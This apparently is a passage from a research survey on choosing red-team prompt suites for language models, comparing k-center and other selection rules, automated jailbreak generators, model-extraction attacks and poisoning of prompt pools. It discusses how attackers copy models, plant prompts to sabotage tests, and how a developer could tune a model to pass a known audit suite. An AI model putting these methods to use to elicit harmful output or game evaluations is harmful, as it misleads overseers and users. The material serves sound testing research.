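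A tester can look for gaps in the pool by comparing it with a list of harms from a different source. If a known dangerous request is far from everything in the pool, the pool needs more prompts of that kind. Experts can write these when a model refuses to. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* starts from the specifications, dividing Anthropic's into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. This makes it easy to see which rules have no test, although a model can still break a single rule in many ways.

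### How later test sets choose their prompts

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) contains a direct comparison of selection rules on red-team material. Its researchers wanted 50 requests to represent 278 harmful ones from HarmBench, and tried ten rules, all of which kept the proportions of HarmBench's categories. They measured the cosine similarity between each of the 278 requests and the nearest selected one. The results for six of the rules were:

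| Selection rule | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| K-center | 0.571 | 0.261 |
| Determinantal point process | 0.566 | 0.257 |
| Facility location, greedy | 0.629 | 0.246 |
| K-means, nearest requests | 0.621 | 0.244 |
| Random | 0.566 | 0.227 |
| K-medoids | 0.630 | 0.219 |

K-center gave the worst-covered request the best coverage, as it is designed to, but its average coverage was barely better than random selection's. The researchers chose facility location for their own tests because its average coverage was high and its worst case was reasonable.

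K-center's advantage also looks smaller when similarity is converted to distance. For embeddings of length one, its lowest similarity corresponds to a covering radius of 1.22, about 2% less than the 1.24 for random selection. With either rule, at least one harmful request has little in common with anything in the suite. The comparison measures similarity between requests, so it can't show which 50 requests would bring out the most kinds of failure.

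Two other benchmarks, both outside safety testing, use the greedy method. *DynaSchedBench* (2026), which tests language models on scheduling problems, starts with the most difficult problem. Difficulty affects only that first pick, so an isolated easy problem can still get in, whereas the weighted method keeps out isolated scenarios with low disagreement. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) uses the greedy method twice, first to choose broad domains that are far apart and then to choose topics within each domain. A tester could do the same, choosing kinds of harm first and then requests within each kind, which would stop one unusual category from taking most of the budget.

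Recent safety test sets have also used simpler methods, such as the random sampling within groups in *TRACE*. *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests systems that supervise language models, used a language model to reject vague or implausible prompts, group those with the same core idea even if the target or setting differed, and select at most one from each group. This may catch duplicates that embeddings place far apart, and it removes the corrupted or absurd prompts that k-center tends to pick. But it does not bound how far the unselected prompts are from the selected ones, and the candidates have to fit into the model's prompt.

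OpenAI also put breadth first in its own test set for the Model Spec. It describes the set as small relative to the document and focused on simple, everyday situations instead of adversarial prompts, and it plans to add denser coverage. Adding prompts to a fixed set may not be enough to find rare failures. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) say in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that fixed test sets miss these failures, so they search for whole categories of ordinary questions that lead a model to violate its specification.

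## Experiments on whether varied prompts find more failures

The experiments described so far did not count the kinds of failure that a k-center suite finds. The closest evidence comes from automated red-teaming, in which a language model writes prompts to test another model. A model trained only to produce successful prompts tends to find one that works and repeat it with small changes, so researchers have tried many ways to keep the prompts varied. Their results show how much variety helps, but they do not test k-center itself, which selects prompts from an existing pool, while most of these methods generate new ones.

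### Variety, failures and kinds of failure

A hundred harmful requests on a hundred topics are varied, but if the model refuses them all, the tester has found no failures. If a hundred rewordings of one request all get harmful answers, the tester has found a hundred failures of a single kind. Variety, failures and kinds of failure need separate measures:

| Quantity | Common measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
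| Variety of wording | Self-BLEU | how many short word sequences each prompt shares with the others (lower is more varied) |
| Variety of wording | Distinct-2 | share of all two-word sequences that are different from one another |
| Variety of topic | average embedding distance | how far apart the prompts are in meaning |
| Failures | success rate | share of prompts that get an answer a judge marks as harmful |
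| Kinds of failure | goals broken | share of harmful requests, or goals, for which at least one prompt succeeds |

The last measure is the closest to behaviour coverage. If G is the set of goals, a suite's score on a model is

$$\frac{|\{g \in G : \text{at least one prompt for } g \text{ succeeds}\}|}{|G|}.$$

Several papers use "coverage" in a weaker sense, such as the share of goals or categories that have at least one prompt in the suite. A suite can have full coverage in this sense without finding any failures.

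It also matters whether a method was trained on the measure used to judge it. If a method was trained to lower Self-BLEU, a low score shows that the training worked, but not that the prompts find more kinds of failure.

### Selecting from a pool of red-team prompts

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran the experiment closest to a tester's problem. They used existing attacks to produce a pool of prompts for 200 HarmBench goals. They selected 500 prompts from the pool by each of four methods and tried them on ten models not used in the selection. One method was random selection, and the other three favoured prompts that had already succeeded against four small models.

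| Selection rule | Success rate | Goals broken | Goals with a prompt in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Most successes on the small models | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Best prompt for each goal, then most successes | 80.3% | 81.0% | 100% |

Choosing the most successful prompts produced about 409 failures per model, compared with 266 for random selection. Both methods caused failures on about 133 of the 200 goals, so the extra 143 failures added almost no new kinds of failure. Choosing prompts for each goal in turn produced 42 fewer failures than choosing by success alone, but caused failures on 37 more goals.

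The comparison between those two rules is the most informative, because both used the small models' results but only one balanced the goals. The balanced suite did better only because it covered every goal. Among the goals that had a prompt in the suite, the prompts chosen by each rule broke about 85%. The same was true in a second experiment with multi-turn conversations, where prompts chosen by success broke 76.1% of the goals and prompts chosen by taking the goals in turn broke 85.5%.

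Balancing prompts across goals would probably help much less without the small models' results. The random suite included 95% of the goals and succeeded on about 70% of those. Adding the missing goals at the same success rate would have raised its total from 66.7% to about 70%. Balance mattered more for the rule that chose prompts by success because that rule had left out 45 goals.

This experiment somewhat favours the balanced rule, because it counts kinds of failure by goal and the rule spreads its prompts over the same goals. The rule was still not guaranteed to do well, since a goal counts only if a prompt succeeds on a new model. Counting failures another way, such as by the type of harm in the answer, could change the ranking.

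Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many failures k-center, random and category-balanced selection each find among safety prompts. *ContextualJailbreak* compares k-center with random selection on harmful requests, but measures only how similar the selected requests are to the rest. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares random with category-balanced selection of safety examples, but uses the examples to fine-tune a model.

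Its method could still help a tester whose pool has no category labels. It compares each example's embedding with reference examples of each kind of harm, assigns the example to the most similar category, and keeps the best matches in each category. These are the most typical examples, so a tester who wants unusual requests should draw at random within each category.

In a direct comparison, people would have to sort the harmful answers into kinds without knowing which rule chose the prompts. The kinds should not be based on the embedding or the categories used for selection, or the number of kinds found would favour one of the rules.

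### Grids of risk and style

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) kept prompts varied by sorting them into a grid of ten risk categories and ten styles of asking, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. A new prompt replaced the old one in its cell if a judge model found that it drew a more unsafe answer. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts succeeded against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, though all four models are now old.

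A full grid can still contain 100 versions of the same prompt, so the number of filled cells does not show how varied the prompts are. To prevent this repetition, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded any new prompt whose wording was too close to that of the prompt it came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more alike (Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79) because the search reused effective prompts across cells.

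The researchers also tested the method on 100 specific harmful behaviours against PAIR, an earlier method that works on one behaviour at a time. Both methods used the same model to write the prompts. According to one judge, the grid method succeeded with 66 prompts on 41 behaviours, and PAIR with 14 prompts on 11 behaviours. The grid method used half as many prompts, 1,000 against 2,000, so its higher counts did not come from more attempts. But the methods differ in more than the variety of their prompts, and the counts depend heavily on the judge. According to a second judge, the grid method succeeded with only 8 prompts on 7 behaviours, and PAIR with one prompt.

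In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a similar grid to train models that write prompts. They argue that embedding distance often misses important differences, such as the type of harm or the style of the request. They rewarded each model for writing a prompt that fitted an assigned cell and drew a harmful answer.

The table compares their method with two others. One was trained to elicit harmful answers, without a reward for variety. The other, based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), rejects prompts that are too close to earlier ones in wording or embedding. The first figure is the share of cells filled, and the second is the total harmfulness score over the grid.

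| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for harmful answers | 58% / 64.4 | 60% / 68.9 | 66% / 80.3 |
| GFlowNets | 81% / 89.0 | 75% / 73.4 | 79% / 97.3 |
| Grid method | 97% / 101.3 | 99% / 95.2 | 97% / 129.6 |

The grid method filled nearly every cell, but its training rewarded it for doing so. A cell counts as filled even if its prompt gets a harmless answer. The total score takes harmfulness into account, and dividing it by the share of cells filled gives a score per filled cell. Compared with GFlowNets, the grid method's score per filled cell was about 5% lower on Llama, 2% lower on Gemma and 8% higher on Qwen, so its higher total on Llama and Gemma came entirely from filling more cells.

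Keeping more prompts in each cell does not add kinds of failure, at least as the grid defines them. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept every prompt whose harmfulness score passed a threshold and ended up with 10,418 prompts against the model Ministral 8B, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Both methods had a variety score (one minus Self-BLEU) of 0.84, but the paper calculated RainbowPlus's score from only the best prompt in each cell, so it does not measure how varied the other 10,000 or so are.

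The RainbowPlus paper also reports a test on HarmBench that counted each of the 400 original requests at most once, however many versions of it succeeded. RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of requests across twelve models, and the strongest earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo, on 77.2%. Almost the whole lead came from Llama 2 7B, where RainbowPlus succeeded on 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo on 36.3%. Without that model, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. On GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo on 20.5%. The figures for earlier methods on the open models came from other papers, so differences in test procedures may also have affected the comparison.

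### Distance from earlier prompts

The method closest to greedy k-center is in work by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*. They trained a model to write prompts and rewarded it for moving away from what it had written before. For a new prompt x, this part of the reward is

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{j}\sum_{x' \in N_j(x)} \cos(x, x'),$$

where N_j(x) contains the j earlier prompts closest to x, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. If j = 1, the reward is highest for the prompt farthest from its nearest earlier prompt. Greedy k-center uses the same rule to choose its next center, but it can only choose from the pool.

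An earlier method, curiosity-driven red-teaming, rewarded the average distance from all earlier prompts. This can reward repeating an outlier more than writing something new, as the eight prompts on a line show. If a model has already written all eight, repeating the prompt at 20 gives an average distance of 13.6, compared with 9.9 for a new prompt at 15. Distance to the nearest earlier prompt ranks the new prompt higher, at 4 compared with 0 for the repeat.

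Zhao and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of GPT-2, a very small model. They measured variety only among the prompts that succeeded, which is more useful than measuring it among all prompts.

| Training | Success rate | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 88.5% | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, high success target | 86.9% | 0.378 |
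| DiveR-CT, medium target | 68.6% | 0.391 |
| DiveR-CT, low target | 48.5% | 0.402 |

The high-target version of DiveR-CT produced much more varied prompts than training for harmful answers alone, with twelve times the average distance, and its success rate was less than two percentage points lower. Switching from the high target to the low one increased the average distance by only 6%, but led to 384 fewer successes per 1,000 prompts.

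The researchers also varied the number of earlier prompts in the reward, keeping the success rate at 68% to 69%. Their second measure of variety was the Vendi score, which is higher when prompts overlap less in meaning.

| Earlier prompts counted | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.388 | 0.113 |
| Nearest 16 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| All | 0.411 | 0.117 |

Counting all earlier prompts gave the largest average distance, which that version optimises, but not the highest Vendi score. The version closest to greedy k-center had the lowest Vendi score. The differences are small compared with the variation over three runs, so they are only weak evidence against using the nearest prompt.

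Neither measure counts kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they noticed a new kind after replacing the safety classifier with one that recognised more categories. DiveR-CT then found prompts related to cybersecurity, which the other methods did not find with the same classifier. This suggests that distance can help uncover a new kind of failure, but only if the classifier can recognise it.

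In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a model to write varied prompts, then trained it to elicit toxic answers while still rewarding some variety. They compared it with four earlier methods, including curiosity-driven red-teaming, on Llama 3.2 1B. The comparison used the harmonic mean of variety (one minus Self-BLEU) and toxicity, where higher is better.

| Method | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Toxicity of answers | Harmonic mean |
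|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 0.466 | 0.341 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| GBRT (gradient-based) | 0.403 | 0.650 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
| GFlowNets | 0.433 | 0.405 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| CALM (also curiosity-driven) | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.946 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

ToxiPrompt scored best on every measure, but one of those measures, Self-BLEU, was also part of its training reward. If CALM had matched ToxiPrompt's Self-BLEU without producing more toxic answers, its harmonic mean would have been 0.749. Variety of wording therefore accounts for about 70% of the gap between their harmonic means.

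Two other results support the improvement in toxicity. Three people rated 20 of the 30 most harmful answers from each method, giving ToxiPrompt an average of 0.850 and CALM 0.517. ToxiPrompt also drew more toxic answers than CALM from two models it had not trained against, by 60% on a Qwen model and 71% on a Mistral model. But Lee and Lee did not count kinds of failure, so the differently worded prompts could all exploit the same weakness.

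### Adaptive random testing of software

For two decades, software testers have debated the value of spreading out test inputs. Bugs often affect a connected region of inputs, such as all numbers between two limits, so a test close to one that passed is likely to pass too. In adaptive random testing, the tester draws a few random candidates, typically ten, and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. This is greedy k-center with a small random pool at each step.

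T. Y. Chen, H. Leung and I. K. Mak introduced the method in 2004 and tested it on published programs. It needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

Chen and Robert Merkel showed in 2008 that this is close to the best possible result when testers know nothing about where the failures are. Suppose a failing region covers a share θ of the inputs and is equally likely to be anywhere. Each test has a chance θ of landing in it, so n tests find it with probability at most nθ, however cleverly the tester spaces them. The expected number of tests up to the first failure is then at least about

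$$\sum_{n=0}^{1/\theta} (1-n\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2\theta}.$$

Random testing needs 1/θ tests on average to find a failure, so spacing the tests out can at most halve that number. The possible gain is smaller for a fixed suite with far fewer than 1/θ tests. With 300 prompts and θ = 0.1%, no selection rule can have more than a 30% chance of finding the failure region, and random selection already has about 26%. K-center can do better only if failures are more likely to be in isolated parts of the pool than in crowded ones.

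Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand argued in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011) that earlier studies of the method had relied on simulations or on programs that failed unrealistically often. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately introduced faults. Calculating the distances between tests took so long that random testing could run far more tests in the same time and find failures sooner. Even with a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly better.

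Supporters responded with faster versions that compare each candidate with fewer earlier tests or use data structures that find near neighbours quickly. They also pointed out that computing distances is worthwhile when running a test or checking its result takes a lot of work. This second point fits language models well, because running and judging a prompt takes far more work than measuring its distances. The two replies address the objection about overhead, but not the finding that a small suite gains little. That finding applies to a red-teamer with only 300 prompts.

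In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025), Juyeon Yoon, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo tried the approach on prompt templates, which combine fixed instructions with an input that changes. They measured how much the inputs differed as strings of text. Their method found failures with fewer tests and produced more varied outputs. It also used the results of earlier tests to choose new ones, so the improvement may not be due to distance alone.

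Other software-testing research steers the search towards harmful answers instead. *How Toxic Can You Get* compares an evolutionary search guided by the toxicity of the answers with random search and other baselines, on five models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The comparison therefore does not test whether keeping inputs far apart helps.

### Measuring distance by text, category or response

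If k-center beats random selection by a wide margin only when failures are isolated, the choice of distance measure matters a great deal, because the same failure can be isolated under one measure and close to many other prompts under another.

Measuring the distance between prompt embeddings takes little compute and doesn't require a list of harms. But general-purpose embeddings mainly capture topic, so this measure can miss a failure that depends on how someone asks.

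Categories can separate requests that an embedding places together. For example, the groups in *TRACE* keep English and Chinese prompts apart, so the selection cannot drop one language by treating translations as duplicates. A tester can also see which combinations of categories have no prompt. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, which Dang and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method. A grid of categories has no cell for a harm that nobody has named, and it doesn't distinguish between prompts in the same cell.

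Distance between the model's responses is closest to what a tester cares about. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, combined it with distance between prompts. Prompt embeddings contributed 70% of the combined distance, and eight scores describing the response's toxicity contributed 30%. They used this distance to keep several groups of prompts developing separately, and compared the results with those of a search without groups. Both searches used Llama 3.1 8B.

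Over five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with groups and 0.47 without, and the prompts found with groups covered more topics. The 95th percentile was nearly the same, at 0.30 with groups and 0.31 without, so keeping groups apart seems to have helped find a few extreme failures rather than making answers more toxic in general. Shelar and Desell did not try grouping by prompt text alone, so their experiment does not show whether the response scores helped.

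Toxicity scores also capture only part of a response. Polite, accurate instructions for making a poison may score about the same as a harmless recipe, because neither contains abusive language. Refusals look alike even when the requests were very different, so if the model refuses nearly everything, response distance gives the tester almost no guidance on what to try next.

Like weighting by disagreement, response distance requires answers to every prompt in the pool before selection begins. Responses from a cheaper model could be used instead, but only if that model fails on similar prompts to the target model. Samvelyan and colleagues found that how often prompts transfer between models varies widely. Of the prompts they developed against Vicuna 7B, 93% also succeeded against Mistral 7B, but only 1% of those developed against Mistral 7B succeeded against Llama 2 7B.

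## What theory says about an attacker using the same method

The proof of the covering guarantee uses only distances and the model's smoothness, so the guarantee holds no matter why someone sends the prompts. A person who wants to copy the model can use the same argument with a few more terms.

### The bound for a copied model

Let f(p) be the original model's score on item p, from 0 to 1, and g(p) the substitute model's score. The attacker queries the original on k centers with covering radius r, then trains the substitute until the two scores differ by at most e on every center. Suppose f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance, and g by at most L_g. For any pool item p, let c be the nearest center.

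1. Between p and c, the original's score changes by at most L_f r.
2. At c, the two models differ by at most e.
3. Between c and p, the substitute's score changes by at most L_g r.

Adding the three gives

$$|f(p)-g(p)| \le |f(p)-f(c)| + |f(c)-g(c)| + |g(c)-g(p)| \le e + (L_f+L_g)\,r.$$

If both constants are 0.5, the radius is 0.4 and e is 0.05, the two models differ by at most 0.45 anywhere in the pool. The tester's margin with the same constant and radius was 0.2.

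The attacker can get the tester's margin without training anything. If the substitute gives every item the score of its nearest center, e is zero, the third step adds nothing, and the limit is L_f r. A tester who assumes that each prompt scores about the same as its center has therefore already made a crude copy of the model's failures.

A trained substitute also has to be about as steep as the answers it imitates. If two centers 0.5 apart score 0.9 and 0.1, a substitute that matches both to within 0.05 must change by at least 0.7 between them, so L_g is at least 1.4. The scores themselves differ by 0.8, so L_f is at least 1.6. With a radius of 0.4, the error bound is then at least 1.25, which is useless because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

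Even a useful limit on the difference between the two models' scores may not guarantee much agreement, which is the share of inputs that both models label the same. If the label changes at a score of 0.5 and the scores can differ by up to 0.45, the labels are guaranteed to match only where the original model's score is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

*On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023) contains a similar bound for models that predict a number. The bound uses the covering radius, there called the fill distance, to limit the largest expected error on unlabelled items. The study assumes that the error on the training items is negligible and uses greedy k-center to make the bound small.

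The theorem of Sener and Savarese also fits an attacker better than a tester, because an attacker trains a classifier on the selected items. The original model supplies the labels, which have no randomness if the model always gives the same image the same label. But Equilbey showed that with such labels, the theorem is informative only at a radius too small to be practical.

### Active learning and model extraction

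Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) formalized the link between the two fields in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. They define an attacker who knows what type of model a service uses, sends the service at most q queries, and produces a copy of the model. The attack succeeds if the copy's error is below a chosen level ε with a chosen probability. They observe that any active learner that makes up its own inputs is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same probability of success, because the attacker can run the learner and send its questions to the service.

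K-center selection is a form of active learning that picks inputs from an existing pool. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concentrated instead on learners that generate their own inputs, because they did not want to assume that the attacker has data like the model's. An attacker who does have such data can use a pool-based learner in the same way, but any guarantee then covers only inputs like those in the pool.

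The clearest proved savings in labels are for halfspaces, classifiers that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary. If each input consists of d numbers, learning a halfspace to within error ε from random examples takes about d/ε labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For some input distributions, an active learner needs only about d log(1/ε). Dividing ε by ten multiplies the first figure by ten but adds only a fixed amount to the second.

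When d = 1, the saving comes from using each answer to choose the next query. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the model answers "no" below some point and "yes" above it. Finding that point to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random queries. Binary search needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining interval. K-center would ignore the answers and space its queries evenly, so it would need about 500, which is better than random selection but misses nearly all of the saving. An attacker can make k-center use the answers indirectly by measuring distances with the substitute model's own features and updating those features after each round, as Sener and Savarese did with the network they were training.

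The result is weaker for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use an existing learning algorithm to conclude that an attacker can copy a tree of yes-or-no questions with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the input, the size of the tree and 1/ε. This shows that the attack is feasible, but not that it needs fewer queries than random selection.

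In a test of the halfspace attack, copying a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs took 900 queries, or nine cents at the price Amazon then charged. When the service randomly gave wrong answers 40% of the time, an attack designed for noisy answers took 36,546 queries, or $3.65.

Another defence draws a slightly different model for each answer, which concentrates the errors near the boundary. It stopped the active learners, because they send most of their queries there. A simpler method that averaged the answers to random inputs still worked, but needed about ten million queries to reach an error of 0.001. The defence therefore stopped attackers from using active learning to reduce the number of queries, but did not prevent the attack. Noisy answers would also force an outside tester to repeat more queries.

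### Why the savings do not carry over to large networks

An active learner of this kind keeps track of which models are still consistent with the answers and chooses queries that rule out many of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that this approach is very complicated to analyse for deep neural networks, and leave the analysis to future work. Even for simpler models, the number of labels an active learner needs can range from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε, depending on which model the attacker is copying. Needing about 1/ε labels is no better than learning from random examples.

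Some small networks are extremely hard to copy exactly. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes how to construct networks that give a non-zero output on only a tiny share of inputs. With three inputs that each take 256 values, a network nine neurons wide can respond to just one combination in 16.8 million. An attacker may have to try a large share of the combinations to find it, and so may a tester if that response is the failure they are looking for. The paper also cites a proof that, for a broad class of learning methods including gradient descent, the number of examples needed to learn a random deep network grows exponentially with its depth.

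Other networks are provably easy to copy. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives efficient methods for networks of depth two and many of depth three, under mild assumptions about their weights. Deeper networks are harder to copy. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines an earlier method that was supposed to need only a polynomial number of queries. In networks trained on small images, some neurons stayed active on almost every random input, and finding an input that switched them off could take a number of queries exponential in the depth. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers neurons despite this problem.

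None of these results establishes how many queries it takes to copy a large language model. The proofs that copying is hard concern specially constructed or random networks, and the efficient methods are for networks with very few layers. Those methods also calculate their own inputs, so they are not evidence that picking varied items from a pool works.

### What each party needs from a selection

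Jagielski and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a free substitute for the model from those who want to study it before attacking it in another way. The first group needs a copy that gives correct answers, while the second needs one that makes the same mistakes. These goals call for different selections:

| Goal | Success | What a selection should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Find every kind of failure | no kind missed | covering radius |
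| Copy the model's skill | correct answers on ordinary inputs | mean distance to a center |
| Copy its mistakes too | agreement on ordinary inputs | mean distance to a center |
| Make an exact copy | the same answer to every possible input | covering radius over all inputs, not just the pool |
| Find one exploitable failure | one bad answer | number of queries before the first failure |

For an attacker who wants high average agreement, the right target is the mean distance from an item to its nearest center, not the covering radius r, because averaging the attacker's bound over the pool replaces r with that mean. In the pool of eight prompts on a line, the best two centers for k-center are 4 and 20, with a mean distance of 2.9. Facility location selects 2 and 11, with a mean distance of 2.0.

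Better selection also cannot remove all disagreement. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small image classifier on the same data as the original, changing only the random elements of training. The models agreed on about 93% of ordinary test images but only about 60% of images made of random noise. Even with the same random starting point and order of examples, agreement on the test images was 93.7%. The term e in the bound applies only to the centers, and a close match there does not ensure one elsewhere.

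Someone looking for a single failure gains the least from covering the pool. Suppose a pool has 100 equally large groups of prompts, and the model always fails on 20 of them and never on the others. Suppose also that the embedding separates the groups perfectly, so that 100 centers include one from each group. The average number of prompts needed is:

| | Random prompts | One from each group, in random order |
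|---|---|---|
| To find the first failure | 5 | 4.8 |
| To find all 20 kinds | 360 | 96 |

Covering the pool saves the tester 264 prompts but the attacker almost none. An attacker may do better with prompts that worked on other models. In the *Jailbreak Distillation* experiment, such prompts produced many more failures but hardly any more kinds of failure. K-center becomes useful for finding a single failure when failures are rare and isolated in the embedding.

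K-center helps both defenders and attackers most when queries are costly, the pool is relevant, the distance measure reflects the model's behaviour, and the goal requires broad coverage. It can save little money on an attack that costs nine cents. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) suggests that proofs of the minimum number of queries could help services decide how many to allow each user. A strict limit would slow attackers but also make careful selection more valuable to them.

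The right pool can save an attacker many queries. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 photographs, an attacker who also trained on unlabelled photographs reached 88% accuracy after 250 queries, while one who trained only on the queried photographs reached 87% after 4,000. The pool was the original model's training photographs without their labels, and few real attackers would have one that good.

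Access to the model also affects which distance measure can be used. A developer can compute distances from the tested model's internal activations, but an outsider has to use a general-purpose embedding or the features of a substitute model. This gives the developer an advantage over an attacker, but an independent tester who can only send prompts doesn't have that advantage.

### Planted prompts in the pool

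A tester who collects prompts from the public may also collect some from people who want the test to fail. K-center makes it easier for them to sabotage the test because it has to select any prompt that is farther than the covering radius from all the others. Fifty such prompts could fill a quarter of a 200-prompt suite, even in a pool of 300,000. A random sample of 200 would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them.

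Planted prompts may reduce coverage only modestly. In a pool with ten effective dimensions, covering the genuine prompts with 150 centers instead of 200 increases the radius by about 3%. But the planted prompts take up a quarter of the suite and can make its results misleading. If the model fails on 20% of the genuine prompts in the suite and none of the planted ones, the suite's failure rate drops to 15%. Weighting each center by the number of prompts it represents largely corrects this, because a planted prompt represents only itself.

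No one seems to have published an attempt to tamper with a k-center test suite, but research on active learning has studied the same weakness in other selection rules. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reviews an attack that adds items near a classifier's decision boundary, where methods that favour uncertain items are likely to choose them. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents harmful training examples designed to look uncertain, which makes the learner more likely to select them. An attacker exploiting k-center would have to make items isolated instead of uncertain.

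*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to add randomness. If an attacker controls a share η of a pool of m items and knows what the learner will query, the attacker can corrupt all of the learner's first ηm queries. Controlling 0.1% of a pool of 300,000 is enough to corrupt the first 300 queries, which could fill a whole suite. If the attacker cannot predict the learner's random choices, the learner can use a method whose number of queries does not grow with the size of the pool. The theorem is about training classifiers, and for the smallest pools it covers, the two cases need similar numbers of queries.

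A tester has several partial defences. Robust k-center can skip at most 30 prompts in a pool this size, so at least 20 of the 50 planted ones could remain. A limit of ten prompts per source would keep a single contributor to 5% of the suite, if the contributor can't pose as several people. The tester could also reserve 50 of the 200 places for randomly chosen prompts. These would almost certainly include no planted prompts, and if the model passed all 50, the tester could be 95% confident that the model's failure rate over the pool was below 6%.

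### What a known suite gives away

Anyone who has the suite and the embedding can measure how far a new prompt is from its nearest center. The covering guarantee is weakest where this distance is largest. An attacker can therefore use a published suite to find where testing was sparse, but the model does not necessarily fail there, so the attacker would still have to find a prompt that works.

Keeping the suite private may also require keeping the pool private. Greedy k-center is deterministic after the first pick, so someone with the same pool, embedding and starting prompt can reproduce the suite exactly. Keeping the starting prompt secret helps only partly, because the method selects the most isolated prompts from almost any start.

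A developer who knows the suite can also adjust the model to pass it. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study audits in which a company may change its model afterwards, as long as it gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The auditor is measuring the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the model can fit any set of answers, the range of differences that remains possible after the audit has width

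$$2 - (s_1 + s_2),$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each group that the auditor tested. After testing 10% of both groups, the width is still 1.8 out of 2. Only the number tested in each group matters, so no way of choosing the queries beats random sampling with the same proportions. K-center loses its advantage here because its guarantee depends on smoothness, and this model can change its answers anywhere outside the suite.

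In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who uses reference data to decide which answers would be plausible from an honest company. They show that a company that knows these data can always find answers that look both plausible and fair, so they recommend keeping the data private. Both studies are about fairness in classifiers with two possible answers, but a developer could exploit a known red-team suite in a similar way by training the model to refuse its prompts.

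Sending a private suite to a company's servers exposes it, because the company may be able to record the prompts. The tester can replace the suite each round, using the old prompts as the initial centers. Failure rates from different rounds are then not directly comparable, but adding a random sample from the same population each round solves this. If the tester draws the sample after the developer has finalized the model, the developer cannot have prepared for those particular prompts.

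## Experiments on copying classifiers through their query interface

The proofs do not show how many queries k-center saves someone who copies an ordinary neural network. *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested this by copying the same classifiers with several selection rules, including k-center and random selection. The classifiers were small even for 2020, so the attacks are outdated, but the experiments are still the most direct measurement of how much k-center helps an attacker.

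### The ActiveThief experiments

In this setting, a company trains a classifier on private data and charges customers for each query. The attacker gets back only a label and never sees the private data. The queries come from public data not labelled for the task, with 120,000 ImageNet photographs for copying image classifiers and 89,000 Wikipedia sentences for text classifiers. Pal and colleagues copied six classifiers, with query budgets of 10,000 to 30,000. The attacker spent a tenth of the budget on random queries, trained a substitute model on the answers, used it to choose the next batch, and repeated this for ten rounds.

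The researchers measured agreement as the share of test inputs from the original model's task to which the substitute and the original gave the same label, correct or not.

K-center measured distances between the substitute's predictions, not between the images or texts themselves. The substitute gives each item a probability for every label, and k-center used these probabilities as the item's coordinates, so two photographs that look nothing alike are at distance zero if the substitute gives them the same probabilities.

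With two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, the substitute's probabilities add up to one, so every item lies on a line from certainly negative to certainly positive, and k-center spreads its picks along that line. If the substitute is confident about most texts, k-center picks far more uncertain ones than random selection would, so its advantage may come partly from choosing uncertain texts and not only from coverage. On the three text tasks, a rule that chose the items with the most uncertain predictions came within 0.2 points of k-center on average.

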